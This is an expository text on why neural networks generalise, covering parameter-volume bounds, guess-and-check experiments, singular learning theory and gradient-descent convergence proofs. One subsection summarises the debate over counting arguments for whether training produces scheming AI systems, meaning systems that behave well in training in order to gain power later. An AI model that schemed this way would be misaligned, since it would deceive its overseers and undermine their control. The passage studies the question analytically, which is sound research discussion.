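Let $p$ be the share of all parameter settings that compute the target function, which gives the right label on every input. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* that the error of a random interpolating solution depends on $p$ only through $\log p$. The proof, slightly simplified here, has three steps.

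Suppose someone draws a long list of random networks before seeing any data, then searches it in order for the first one that fits the $m$ training examples. If each network has probability $p$ of computing the target function, the chance that none of the first $k$ does is $(1-p)^k\le e^{-pk}$, which is at most $\delta/2$ when $k=\ln(2/\delta)/p$. If one of them does, the search ends within the first $k$ networks, because the target function fits every sample.

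A network with true error above $\varepsilon$ fits all $m$ examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m\le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. By the union bound, the chance that any of the first $k$ networks has such an error and still fits is at most $ke^{-\varepsilon m}$. Setting this to $\delta/2$ as well gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{err}\le\frac{\ln\frac1p+\ln\frac2\delta+\ln\ln\frac2\delta}{m}$$

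The argument resembles the PAC-Bayes bounds, with the distribution the parameters are drawn from acting as the prior. The bound has no square root because a network with a high true error rate is much less likely to get every training example right than to make somewhat fewer training errors than expected.

Suppose one in a million settings of the shopper's classifier computes the right rule. For 1,000 mangoes and $\delta=0.05$, a random solution has an error of at most 1.9%. If the share is only $10^{-1000}$, the bound for 60,000 examples is still 3.8%, although no computer could find such a solution by guessing. Another bound by Buzaglo and colleagues implies that, in the second case, fewer than one in $10^{50}$ interpolating settings have an error above 5%, for almost every training set.

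### A small network inside a large one

Many parameter settings of a large network compute the same function, and simple functions have the most such settings, so $p$ can be larger than parameter counting suggests. If only one setting of a million parameters computed the target function, and each parameter had four possible values, $\ln 1/p$ would be about 1.4 million, which is far too large for the bound to be useful.

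Buzaglo and colleagues assume that each weight takes one of $Q$ values, including zero, with equal probability, and that a narrow network, the teacher, computes the target function. A wider network of the same depth computes the same function if a few of its units have the teacher's weights and every weight leading into those units from the other units is zero. The other units then have no effect on the output, so the weights leading into them can take any value, and each combination of values gives another network that computes the target function.

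The table applies this count to a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and one output. The teacher has 10 units in each hidden layer, $Q$ is 4, and there are 60,000 training examples.

| Which parameters must have particular values | Number | $\ln 1/p$ | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,787,001 | 2,477,000 | 41 |
| Those needed to copy the teacher | 18,861 | 26,100 | 0.44 |
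| Those needed when each unit has its own scale | 11,952 | 16,600 | 0.28 |
| Those of the teacher alone | 7,971 | 11,100 | 0.18 |

In the third row, each unit multiplies its weighted sum by an extra parameter, as units do in many practical networks. Setting that parameter and the unit's offset to zero switches the unit off, which leaves more of the other weights free. Widening the network raises the count fairly little in either case. Doubling the width of both hidden layers triples the number of parameters but raises the count in the second row only from 18,861 to 29,861.

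The bound requires a teacher that makes no mistakes, and nobody knows how small such a teacher could be for real images. Buzaglo and colleagues worked backwards from the test errors of networks trained on ImageNet to the teacher sizes that would explain them. For a ResNet-18 with an error of 30%, the teacher could have one eighth of the channels in each layer, or about 241,000 parameters. For a ResNet-50 with an error of 25%, it could have one twentieth of the channels, or about 159,000 parameters. These teachers are not tiny, so the explanation is plausible, but ordinary training may not be able to find them even if they exist.

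### Continuous weights and wrong labels

If the weights can take any real value, the probability that a random weight exactly equals the teacher's is zero, so the count above no longer works. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) solves this for ReLU networks of any depth, with weights drawn uniformly from a bounded interval. The proof lets each copied weight vary within a small range around the teacher's value. Each spare unit gets a strongly negative offset and tiny weights from the copied units, so its ReLU outputs zero even if these values change slightly, and its outgoing weights can take any value in the interval. These settings have a positive volume, which the proof compares with the volume of settings that fit the data but generalise badly.

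Suppose a network of width $w$ and depth $d$ approximates the target function to within half of a chosen tolerance. For a random solution of width $W$ and depth $D$ that fits the training data to within the full tolerance, the probability of missing the target by more than the tolerance on a fresh input is at most about

$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{m}$$

up to logarithms and factors for the numbers of inputs and outputs. With $w=10$, $d=3$, $W=1{,}000$ and $D=10$, the numerator is 300,000, while the large network has about 10 million parameters. The factor $d$ is there because a small change in an early layer can grow as it passes through the later ones, so the weights of a deep teacher may have to stay in a very narrow range. For teachers that are less sensitive to such changes, the factor can be much smaller.

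The theorem also covers training sets in which an adversary has changed $k$ of the labels by a bounded amount. The random solution has to fit these labels too, so the teacher alone no longer fits the data. The proof adds a small memorising part to the teacher, with a narrow spike at each corrupted point, and spreads the spikes over the layers. This combined network is wrong only near the corrupted points. Its existence limits the error to about

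$$\frac{W\,(wD+k)\,d}{m}$$

under mild conditions on the inputs and the range of the weights. If a fixed share $\epsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the bound is roughly proportional to $W\epsilon$ for a suitable depth and sample size. Madhow and Wang compare this to tempered overfitting, but the factor $W$ makes the guarantee weak. With 1% of the labels corrupted, it is vacuous for any network wider than 100 units, even without the constants. It also grows slowly with the sample size in the long run, so it does not describe what happens as data accumulate.

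### Guess-and-check in practice

The theorems show that random solutions generalise when a small enough network could produce the labels. Testing whether they generalise as well as trained networks requires experiments, which take a lot of compute because a classifier that labels two classes at random fits 16 examples once in 65,536 attempts and 32 examples about once in 4.3 billion.

Chiang and colleagues used very small training sets to compare SGD with guess-and-check and with Pattern Search, a gradient-free optimiser that changes parameters by trial and error. Both alternatives reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's, and the researchers concluded that the implicit bias of gradient descent is not needed to explain generalisation.

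Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced part of this result to the starting weights. They used each method to find 2,000 networks that fitted 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7, all with the architecture LeNet, a small convolutional network. When they drew every weight uniformly between $-1$ and 1, as in the earlier study, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and guess-and-check 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that practitioners use, SGD averaged 96.3%, while guess-and-check stayed about the same.

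Large starting weights produce large outputs, so the loss is already close to zero when the network first fits the data. The gradients then nearly vanish, and training ends with a small margin. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess-and-check, because multiplying a layer of these networks by a positive constant doesn't change their classifications. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found, which already fitted the training data perfectly. Further training improved the test accuracy of almost all of them, to about the level SGD reached from an ordinary start. Solutions this good must occupy only a small part of the volume of interpolating solutions, at least for training sets of 16 images.

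They then varied width and depth separately, using LeNet, fully connected networks and small ResNets on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The training sets had at most 32 examples.

| Change to the network | Trained by SGD | Random solutions | Share of random settings that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider layers | Better | About the same | About the same |
| More layers | Worse or the same | Worse | Smaller |

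Width therefore helped because SGD found solutions with larger margins in wider networks. Depth also hurt random solutions, so that harm came from the architecture. Peleg and Hein don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do well with more data, and they suspect that random solutions would too.

### Larger training sets

Methods from molecular dynamics can estimate the volume of solutions that random search would never find. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used them in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability* to estimate how much of parameter space corresponds to each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the test performance that took up the most volume was often as good as that of a carefully tuned SGD run, or better. In one of their examples, the advantage over SGD disappeared when the network was wide enough.

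Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, proposed that the two sets of results differ because of the amount of training data. For networks whose weights are all $+1$ or $-1$, they estimated how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, takes a random walk through the settings and penalises each combination more every time the walk visits it. Once the walk visits all combinations equally often, the penalties show how common each one is. The largest runs took more than 600 hours on several GPUs.

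The table shows test accuracy for the smallest network tested, which has about 76,000 weights and classifies examples into all ten categories. The "random" column gives the test accuracy at which interpolating weight settings are most common. The trained networks used Adam, with either the full training set or a small batch at each step.

| Dataset | Training images | Random | Full batch | Small batches |
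|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| FashionMNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

The lead of trained networks over randomly drawn ones shrank from 24–31 percentage points to 6–14. The same happened in most of the comparisons, which included a deeper and a wider network, though for the deeper network on MNIST it grew a little between 300 and 600 images.

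These leads are bound to shrink as both accuracies approach 100%, so the ratio of the errors matters too. On MNIST, the smallest random network made 1.7 times as many errors as the full-batch one with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio also rose for the other two architectures. On FashionMNIST it fell for all three, from 1.7 to 1.4 in the smallest. Pakman and colleagues' explanation therefore fits FashionMNIST better than MNIST, though training still had a clear advantage on both at 600 images. They also caution that networks with binary weights differ from ordinary ones.

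### Matrix factorisation

When the task is to complete a table by matrix factorisation, random solutions are provably worse than trained ones. As the matrices get wider, guess-and-check finds worse solutions, while gradient descent still tends to find low-rank tables. Random solutions get better as the number of matrices multiplied together grows.

Each entry in the product of two random weight matrices is a sum over all the hidden units. If the matrices are very wide, the entries behave like independent draws from a normal distribution. The known entries then contain no information about the missing ones, so choosing products that match the known entries does not help to fill in the rest.

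Multiplying more matrices has the opposite effect, because each one stretches some directions more than others and these differences accumulate. In a product of random 2 by 2 matrices with normally distributed entries, the ratio of the larger singular value to the smaller typically doubles with each added matrix. After ten matrices the ratio is around 1,000, and the product is close to rank 1. A random solution that matches the known entries is then likely to have low rank, which is the right structure for the task.

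Experiments on image classifiers have given mixed results. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, random solutions generalised worse in deeper networks, while width made no difference. In five of Pakman and colleagues' six comparisons, random solutions generalised slightly better in the wider network than in the smallest one. The volume hypothesis therefore seems to hold better for some architectures and tasks than others, and no known rule predicts which.

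### SGD as a Bayesian sampler

Guess-and-check draws random weights from a prior and keeps only the settings that fit the data, so it samples from a Bayesian posterior. If SGD produced each function about as often as this sampling does, the bound for random solutions would apply to trained networks too.

Mingard and colleagues report that a 2021 comparison, to which Mingard also contributed, found the two probabilities to be close for many datasets and architectures. That comparison estimated the Bayesian probability using a Gaussian process approximation for very wide networks. Peleg and Hein object that this approximation does not apply to networks of practical width.

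For their small networks, Mingard and colleagues calculated the Bayesian prediction without this approximation. They multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity by the chance that functions of that complexity fit the training set. The result matched the main trends in what SGD-trained networks learned, across targets of different complexity and training sets of different sizes.

The calculation also shows that the preference for simple functions has to be strong enough to offset the larger number of complex ones. The number of functions of complexity $K$ grows like $2^K$. With ordinary starting weights, the probability of each one falls roughly like $2^{-K}$, so the two cancel and all levels of complexity are about equally likely. In the networks with the wider distribution of starting weights, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times more probable than the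 average function, but this was not enough, which accounts for those networks' larger errors.

Mingard and colleagues recorded each function as soon as the network fitted its training data. Peleg and Hein trained for 60 epochs, and much of SGD's advantage in their experiments appeared after the network had fitted the data, as the margins grew. This difference in stopping time may explain part of the disagreement, though even after one epoch SGD did better than guess-and-check at similar margins.

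Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think SGD probably does not sample from the exact Bayesian posterior, because within a single valley of the loss, curvature affects where SGD ends up differently from how it affects Bayesian sampling. They find a weaker claim more plausible, that the chance of SGD ending in a valley is proportional to the valley's volume under the initialisation distribution.

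Researchers tested whether solutions that generalise occupy more volume by estimating the volume around trained networks. For a language model with 31 million parameters, randomly drawn parameters have about a one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ chance of landing in the surrounding region where its predictions barely change. Networks that had overfitted occupied smaller regions than networks that generalised, as the hypothesis predicts. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) similarly reports that networks trained with extra, wrongly labelled examples had minima with much smaller volumes. It also notes that adding data changes the loss landscape, including which minima are large. These measurements show that good solutions tend to have more volume than bad ones, but not that SGD finds solutions with probability proportional to their volume.

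### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how volume controls the error of Bayesian learning. Let $V(c)$ be the volume of parameter settings whose true loss is within $c$ of the minimum. As $c$ shrinks to zero,

$$V(c)\sim c^{\lambda}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The exponent $\lambda$ is called the learning coefficient. If the loss curves upwards in all $N$ directions, the near-optimal settings form an ellipsoid with a radius proportional to $\sqrt c$, so $\lambda=N/2$. If many settings are equally good, the volume shrinks more slowly and $\lambda$ is smaller.

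Suppose a network has two weights and output $w_1w_2x$, the right answer is always zero, and the average squared input is 1. Its loss is then $(w_1w_2)^2$, which is zero whenever either weight is zero. If both weights are drawn uniformly between $-1$ and 1, about 5.6% of settings have a loss below 0.0001. If the loss were $w_1^2+w_2^2$, which is zero only when both weights are zero, the share would be 0.008%. The learning coefficient is $\tfrac12$ for the first loss and 1 for the second.

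A short calculation shows how $\lambda$ enters the error. With $m$ examples, a Bayesian posterior weights each setting roughly in proportion to $e^{-mc}$, where $c$ is its excess loss. The volume of settings with excess loss near $c$ is proportional to $c^{\lambda-1}$, so the posterior distribution of $c$ is proportional to $c^{\lambda-1}e^{-mc}$. Its average is

$$\frac{\lambda}{m}$$

This calculation treats the training loss as equal to the true loss. Watanabe's theory accounts for the difference and gives the same leading term for a predictor that averages over the posterior, provided that the network can represent the true distribution. A million-parameter network with an ordinary minimum has $\lambda=500{,}000$ and needs 50 million examples to reach an excess loss of 0.01, compared with 50,000 if $\lambda$ were 500.

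The number of parameters therefore matters only through $\lambda$. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introduction to the theory, argues that "overparametrized" models are so not really overparametrised, and that broad basins are only part of the explanation. Researchers have used local versions of $\lambda$ to measure the complexity of trained networks. However, the theorem about the error applies to Bayesian sampling as the amount of data grows without limit. A variant of SGD that adds random noise to each step does sample from the posterior in principle, but only after unrealistically long training. Nobody has proved that ordinary SGD comes close to doing so.

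### Counting arguments about scheming

Similar arguments appear in a dispute over whether trained AI systems would scheme, that is, behave well during training in order to gain power later. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses a counting argument that training seems more likely to produce a schemer, because many goals would give a system a reason to scheme and few would lead it to behave well for the intended reasons. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning predicts that networks always overfit, since far more functions memorise the training data than generalise. Evan Hubinger and others answered that the argument should count parameter settings or programs instead of functions, which favours simple solutions and so correctly predicts generalisation. The volume results support this answer on overfitting,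 because random parameters do favour simple functions, but they do not show whether schemers occupy more or less volume than systems with the intended goals. The bound does not exclude a schemer that behaves well on the training distribution, because its true error there is low. Which kind is more common would depend on how many parameters each needs to represent its goals and reasoning, which nobody has measured, and on how closely the probability that SGD finds a solution matches that solution's volume.

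## Settings where gradient descent provably stays inside a covered set

The volume results would explain why trained networks generalise if SGD were about as likely to find each solution as a random draw is, but nobody has proved this. A more direct approach is to follow the weights from random initialisation through training and prove a limit on how far they can move. For some networks, this gives a complete proof that the trained network has low true error.

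### What a complete proof needs

Such a proof has to establish three things about the same network and the same training run:

- Approximation: some setting of the weights close to the random start predicts well.
- Optimisation: gradient descent reaches a training loss about as low as that setting's.
- Generalisation: every setting that training can visit lies in a set with a small covering number, so a low training loss implies a low true loss.

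These requirements conflict. Longer training can reach better solutions, but it also lets gradient descent visit a larger set, and a small network may have no good solution near its starting weights. Extra parameters help because a network with more random parts is more likely to have a good solution nearby.

Proving only the optimisation part is not enough because, as Kohler and Krzyżak (2022) point out in *Analysis of the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network*, networks that minimise the training loss do not, in general, do well on new data. They avoided this problem by limiting the size and number of gradient steps, and proved all three parts for a network trained with a penalty on its output weights. Drews and Kohler (2023), in *Analysis of the expected $L_2$ error of an over-parametrized deep neural network*, removed the penalty. Both results match the best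 possible rate only for very rough targets. Kohler (2025), in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression*, extended the results to smoother targets.

### Kohler's proof

Suppose the shopper takes $d$ measurements of each of $m$ mangoes to predict its sweetness. The target function gives the average sweetness of all mangoes with the same measurements, which is the best possible prediction. The theorem assumes that the target has smoothness $p$. For $p=2$, its slopes must exist everywhere and change by at most a constant times the distance moved. A larger $p$ requires more derivatives. Charles Stone proved in 1982 that no method can guarantee an excess error that shrinks faster than $m^{-2p/(2p+d)}$ for all such targets.

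The network is a weighted sum of $K$ small networks that run side by side:

$$f_\theta(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{K}a_j\,g_j(x)$$

Each $g_j$ has a fixed depth and width, and its units use the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ instead of the ReLU. The output weights $a_j$ start at zero, and the weights inside each $g_j$ start at random values.

The generalisation part begins with a limit on how far the weights can move. A small enough gradient step lowers the training loss by at least half the step size times the squared length of the gradient. Adding this up over $t$ steps of size $\eta$ gives

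$$\|\theta_t-\theta_0\|\le\sqrt{2\,\eta t\,\big(L_S(\theta_0)-L_S(\theta_t)\big)}$$

Kohler chooses the step size and the number of steps so that $\eta t$ is about $1/(m\ln m)$. For 10,000 examples and a starting loss of 1, the full weight vector then moves by at most about 0.005, leaving out constants. The weights therefore stay almost as small as they started, which limits how sharply the network's output can bend. If the first-layer weights are at most $A$ and the absolute values of the output weights sum to at most $C$, every $k$-th derivative of the output is at most a constant times $CA^k$.

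A function with limited derivatives is easy to cover. We can divide the input space into small cubes and replace the function on each cube by a polynomial, so the cover only has to list polynomials. The logarithm of the covering number at distance $\alpha$ is then roughly proportional to the number of cubes,

$$A^d\left(\frac{C}{\alpha}\right)^{d/k}$$

The number of small networks matters only through its effect on $C$. The logistic function has bounded derivatives of every order, so we can choose $k$ large enough to make the second factor grow more slowly than any given power of $m$.

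Kohler's approximation argument also uses cubes, with a separate polynomial approximating the target on each cube and steep logistic units switching between them. With $A$ of order $m^{1/(2p+d)}\ln m$, there can be about $m^{1/(2p+d)}$ cubes along each side. For $p=2$, $d=2$ and 10,000 examples, that is 4.6 per side, or about 22 in total. The squared approximation error is about $4.6^{-4}=0.0022$. The error from learning from a finite sample is about the number of cubes divided by the number of examples, which is also 0.0022. Smaller cubes would reduce the approximation error but require a larger cover.

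We still need to show that the good approximation lies close to the starting parameters. If a small network has 20 weights and each must land within a given 1% of its range, one random draw succeeds with probability $10^{-40}$, so we need about $10^{40}$ small networks to expect one success. Kohler's network contains so many small networks that it has many near-copies of each one the approximation needs. Spreading the output weight over these copies shortens the distance. Raising one output weight from 0 to 1 moves the parameters by 1, but raising the output weights of 10,000 near-copies from 0 to 0.0001 each has nearly the same effect on the sum and moves the parameters by only 0.01.

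Gradient descent then finds a solution that is about as good. Because the weights barely move, the network stays close to its linear approximation, for which the squared loss is convex. The standard argument for convex functions shows that, for any good setting $\theta^*$ close enough to the start,

$$L_S(\theta_T)\le L_S(\theta^*)+\frac{\|\theta^*-\theta_0\|^2}{2\eta T}+\text{small terms}$$

Putting the parts together, Kohler proves that the expected excess error is at most a constant times

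$$m^{-\frac{2p}{2p+d}+\epsilon}$$

for any $\epsilon>0$, which is almost Stone's limit. The theorem applies to any smoothness $p$ of at least one half, provided that the inputs are bounded and very large labels are rare.

### What the rate means in two and in a hundred dimensions

The table uses $p=2$ and leaves out $\epsilon$ and the constant, which the theorem does not specify.

| Inputs $d$ | Exponent $2p/(2p+d)$ | Rate at 10,000 examples | Extra data needed to halve the error |
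|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.0022 | 2.8 times |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.072 | 11 times |
| 100 | 0.038 | 0.70 | 67 million times |
| 784 (an MNIST image) | 0.005 | 0.95 | $2\times10^{59}$ times |

With 100 inputs, the data support only about 1.09 cubes per side, so the approximation can hardly distinguish one part of the input space from another. The target would need smoothness $p=50$ for the error to shrink like $1/\sqrt m$. Stone's limit applies to every method, so a better proof cannot improve these figures without a stronger assumption about the target or the inputs.

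### How the prescribed training differs from practice

| Choice | Kohler's theorem | Ordinary practice |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A sum of separate small networks with logistic units | Connected layers, often with ReLU units |
| Starting output weights | All zero | Small random numbers |
| Starting first-layer weights | Random, in a range that grows like $m^{1/(2p+d)}\ln m$ | Small random numbers, whose scale does not depend on the amount of data |
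| Step size | Proportional to $1/(mK^3)$ | Often between 0.001 and 0.1, chosen by trial |
| Number of steps | Proportional to $K^3/\ln m$ | Until the training loss is near zero or the held-out error stops falling |

The theorem's least realistic requirement is the number of small networks, $K$. For $p=2$ and $d=2$, each network has depth 3 and width 72, and $K$ has to grow faster than $m^{43{,}062}$. The step size is then so small that ordinary computer arithmetic could not represent the weights' movement.

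The theorem also covers far less training than usual, measured by the sum of the step sizes. For 50,000 examples, this sum is about 0.000002 before constants, compared with 53 in the VGG run that finished in 329 steps of size 0.16. The two sums are not directly comparable, because a network with more parameters changes its output more for the same sum, but the short path still matters for what the theorem explains.

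If the labels are pure noise, the target is a constant, which is as smooth as a function can be, so the theorem still holds. The trained network must then predict roughly the average label everywhere, and its training loss must stay close to the variance of the labels. The networks of Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, memorised random labels. Kohler's network has ample capacity to do the same, but training stops before it can. The proof therefore explains why a very large network can generalise after restricted training, but it does not cover networks that fit noisy labels exactly.

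### Pruning before training

Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer (2026), in *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning*, bring training closer to practice. They randomly prune a fully connected network before training, so that each unit after the first hidden layer keeps only $r$ of its incoming connections. A line search chooses each step size, starting at $1/m$ and halving it until the loss falls by at least half the step size times the squared norm of the gradient. Training stops when the step sizes add up to 1, so it takes at least $m$ steps.

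The resulting excess error is at most a constant times

$$(\ln m)^{4dD+3}\;m^{-\frac{2p}{2p+d}}$$

where $D$ is the depth. This removes the $\epsilon$ from the exponent, but the logarithmic factor is enormous. For $p=2$, $d=2$ and the smallest allowed depth of 2, it is $(\ln m)^{19}$, and the whole expression stays above 1 until $m$ reaches about $10^{61}$. The width must grow faster than $m^{3{,}082}$ in this case, which is much less than before but still impossible.

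The paper also proves a faster rate when the inputs lie close to a surface of lower dimension $d^*$, which then replaces $d$ in the exponent of $m$. Photographs may well have this structure, since most arrangements of pixels don't look like anything. But the theorem allows only a tiny distance from the surface. For 100 inputs near a two-dimensional surface, with $p=2$ and 10,000 examples, the permitted distance is below $10^{-28}$. The range of the starting weights also depends on $d^*$ and $p$, which a practitioner would not know.

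The method worked in simulations with networks of ordinary size. Kohler and colleagues fitted curves with a single input, using a pruned network of width 2,000 and choosing the weight range and stopping time on held-out data. The comparison networks started from the usual small weights and were trained with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001. With 100 noisy examples, the median error was 0.0086 for the pruned network and 0.0136 for an ordinary one with three hidden layers. With 400 examples, the errors were 0.0035 and 0.0037. A smoothing spline, a standard method for such curves, had a lower median error than the pruned network in all six settings. The theorem does not cover these simulations, because the network was far too narrow and the test curve had a jump.

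### The near-linear regime

Kohler's argument relies on the network staying close to its linear approximation. Very wide fully connected networks also stay close to theirs, which is why the neural tangent kernel describes them. A layer of width 10,000 with standard normal starting weights has a weight matrix of size about 10,000, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If training moves the weights by 100 in the same measure, they change by only 1%.

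Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, used this regime to prove a bound for deep ReLU networks with two classes and the logistic loss. They assume that the linear approximation at the start can separate the training data. More exactly, there must be a direction $v$ of length 1 in parameter space such that, for every training example,

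$$y_i\,\big\langle v,\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x_i)\big\rangle\ge\gamma$$

The number $\gamma$ is the tangent-kernel margin. Moving a distance of $2\ln T/\gamma$ in the direction $v$ gives reference weights $\bar\theta$ with a training loss of at most $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of steps. This is the approximation part of the proof. For the optimisation part, Li and colleagues show that every gradient step satisfies

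$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\bar\theta\|^2\le\|\theta_t-\bar\theta\|^2-\eta L_S(\theta_t)+3\eta L_S(\bar\theta)$$

As long as the training loss is well above that of the reference weights $\bar\theta$, each step brings the weights closer to $\bar\theta$. The weights therefore stay inside a ball around $\bar\theta$, and the average training loss shrinks like $1/(\gamma^2T)$ up to logarithmic factors.

The generalisation part bounds the Rademacher complexity of all the networks in this ball. It shrinks like $1/(\gamma\sqrt m)$, with some extra factors for depth. When the training loss is close to zero, the gap is of the order of the complexity squared, so the true loss, averaged over the training steps, is at most about

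$$\frac{D^6}{m\gamma^2}$$

up to logarithms. Earlier bounds for deep ReLU networks shrank only like $1/\sqrt m$, and a bound for smooth activations that shrank like $1/m$ grew exponentially with depth. Li and colleagues avoided the exponential factor with a cover of the inputs instead of the functions. They first limit how much the network's output changes on a finite grid of inputs and then extend the limit to the inputs in between. The grid has exponentially many points, but the required width depends only on the logarithm of that number.

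The bound distinguishes real labels from random ones. No classifier can predict random labels on new data, so the bound cannot be small for them, and $\gamma$ must shrink at least as fast as about $1/\sqrt m$. Real labels can have a much larger margin. Unlike Kohler's theorem, this one also covers training that fits every example, but it requires a width of at least about $m^3D^{16}d/\gamma^8$. For depth 5 and a margin of 0.1, the bound falls to 0.1 at about 16 million examples. With an input dimension of 100, the required width is then about $10^{43}$, even without constants and logarithms.

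Li and colleagues trained networks of width 128 on a task whose label depends on two of $d$ coordinates. The margin on this task is of order $1/d$, so the theorem predicts an error proportional to $d^2/m$. The measured test error was about $0.15\,d^2/m$. The predicted scaling can evidently hold at widths far below those the proof requires, at least for shallow networks on this task.

### Deep regression without a margin

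Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*, treat regression with noisy labels, where no margin is available. They compare the deep ReLU network with gradient descent on the limiting kernel. Leaving out logarithms and smaller terms, the excess error is at most of order

$$\frac{(\eta T)^\nu}{m}+\frac{1}{(\eta T)^{2\beta}}+\frac{D^{14/3}(\eta T)^4}{W^{1/3}}$$

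where $W$ is the width. The first term is the cost of fitting noise, which grows with training, and the second is the part of the target that training has not yet learned. The third limits how much the network differs from the kernel method, and it vanishes as the width grows. The number $\beta$ measures how smooth the target is relative to the kernel, and $\nu$, between 0 and 1, measures how many different patterns the kernel can learn easily.

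Stopping when $\eta T$ is about $m^{1/(2\beta+\nu)}$ balances the first two terms and gives the rate $m^{-2\beta/(2\beta+\nu)}$, the best possible for kernel methods under the same assumptions. Zhou and colleagues prove this rate for both full-batch gradient descent and SGD. For $\beta=\tfrac12$, $\nu=1$ and 10,000 examples, the theorem gives about 100 full-batch steps with a constant size of at most 0.2. These values are ordinary, but with depth 5 and 100 inputs the width has to be at least about $6\times10^{39}$.

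The number of inputs $d$ does not appear in this example's $1/\sqrt m$ rate, but it affects the rate through $\beta$. For a shallow ReLU network with inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the kernel's eigenvalues shrink like $i^{-d/(d-1)}$. A target with smoothness $p$ then has $\beta$ of about $p/d$, and $\nu$ is $(d-1)/d$. The exponent is then $2p/(2p+d-1)$, which for $p=2$ and $d=100$ is 0.039, almost the same as in Kohler's theorem. Assuming $\beta=\tfrac12$ for 100 inputs means assuming a target with about 50 derivatives.

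### The cost of staying near the start

These theorems answer both questions about generalisation by identifying a set of networks with low true error and proving that gradient descent stays inside it. The proofs keep the weights so close to their initial values that the network's features hardly change. Kohler shows that his rate still holds if training changes only the output weights and leaves the rest at their random values. Drews and Kohler say their network is based on "representation guessing instead of representation learning".

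Some targets, such as the earlier one that depends on only one of 1,000 inputs, are much easier for networks that learn features. Widening a network in the near-linear regime would not help with these targets, because extra width only brings it closer to the kernel method.

Prior knowledge can replace some of the missing feature learning. Drews and Kohler consider targets that are sums of functions of at most $d^*$ inputs each, and build a separate part of the network for every group of $d^*$ inputs. The rate then depends on $d^*$ instead of $d$. But the designer has to supply this structure, and covering every pair among 100 inputs takes 4,950 parts. Kohler leaves open whether a similar result holds for gradient descent when the target is a composition of simple functions.

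Mean-field theory also describes very wide networks, and it allows the features to change during training. It tracks how the distribution of the units' weights evolves, but many of its results cover only shallow networks or infinitely wide ones. A similar proof for networks that learn features would need bounds on how fast the output changes far from the starting weights, and Li and colleagues leave open whether their bounds still hold there.

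## Small circuits: strong guarantees without a proof that training finds them

Theorems that follow gradient descent from the starting weights to a low true error need far too many examples once a target has 100 inputs and no structure beyond smoothness. Many useful targets have more structure, because they consist of simple steps that each use the results of the step before. Much stronger guarantees exist for these targets, but they apply to the network with the lowest penalised loss or to the smallest circuit that fits the data, and nobody has proved that gradient descent finds either.

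### Targets built from simple steps

Smoothness helps when every new input has training examples close by, because a smooth function gives similar outputs for similar inputs. When inputs have many dimensions, even the nearest training example is usually far away.

Splitting the target into steps can avoid this. Suppose 15 measurements of a mango determine its sweetness, acidity and juiciness, which in turn determine the scores of 20 tasters. The step from measurements to qualities has many inputs but may be very smooth. The step from qualities to scores may be rough, because a small change in a quality can change a taster's score sharply, but it has only three inputs. Learning the scores directly from the measurements means learning a rough function of 15 inputs.

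Jacot and colleagues proved how much the split helps. Suppose step $\ell$ has $d_\ell$ inputs and $\nu_\ell$ derivatives. At the global minimum of a penalised loss, their chain of wide shallow networks has a true loss of order

$$m^{-\frac{2}{2+r}},\qquad r=\max_\ell\,\max\Big\{\frac{d_\ell+3}{\nu_\ell},\,2\Big\}$$

Only the hardest step affects the exponent. Their artificial data had the same shape as the mango example. The table uses one of their settings, where the inner function has eight derivatives and the outer one has two.

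| Calculation | Exponent | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| One rough function of 15 inputs | 0.21 | 27 times |
| The theorem for two steps | 0.40 | 5.7 times |
| The formula that best matched the experiments | 0.50 | 4 times |

In the experiments, test error fell faster with more data for deep networks than for kernel methods or shallow networks. The advantage over shallow networks was greatest when the inner function was easy and the outer one hard. The measured rates were too noisy to determine the exact formula.

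The saving in data is larger for longer chains. Suppose successive steps reduce 64 inputs to 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and each step has as many derivatives as inputs. The theorem's exponent is then 0.44, so halving the error takes about five times as much data. The composition as a whole may have only two derivatives, in which case a method that treats it as one function of 64 inputs needs about 131,000 times as much data to halve the error.

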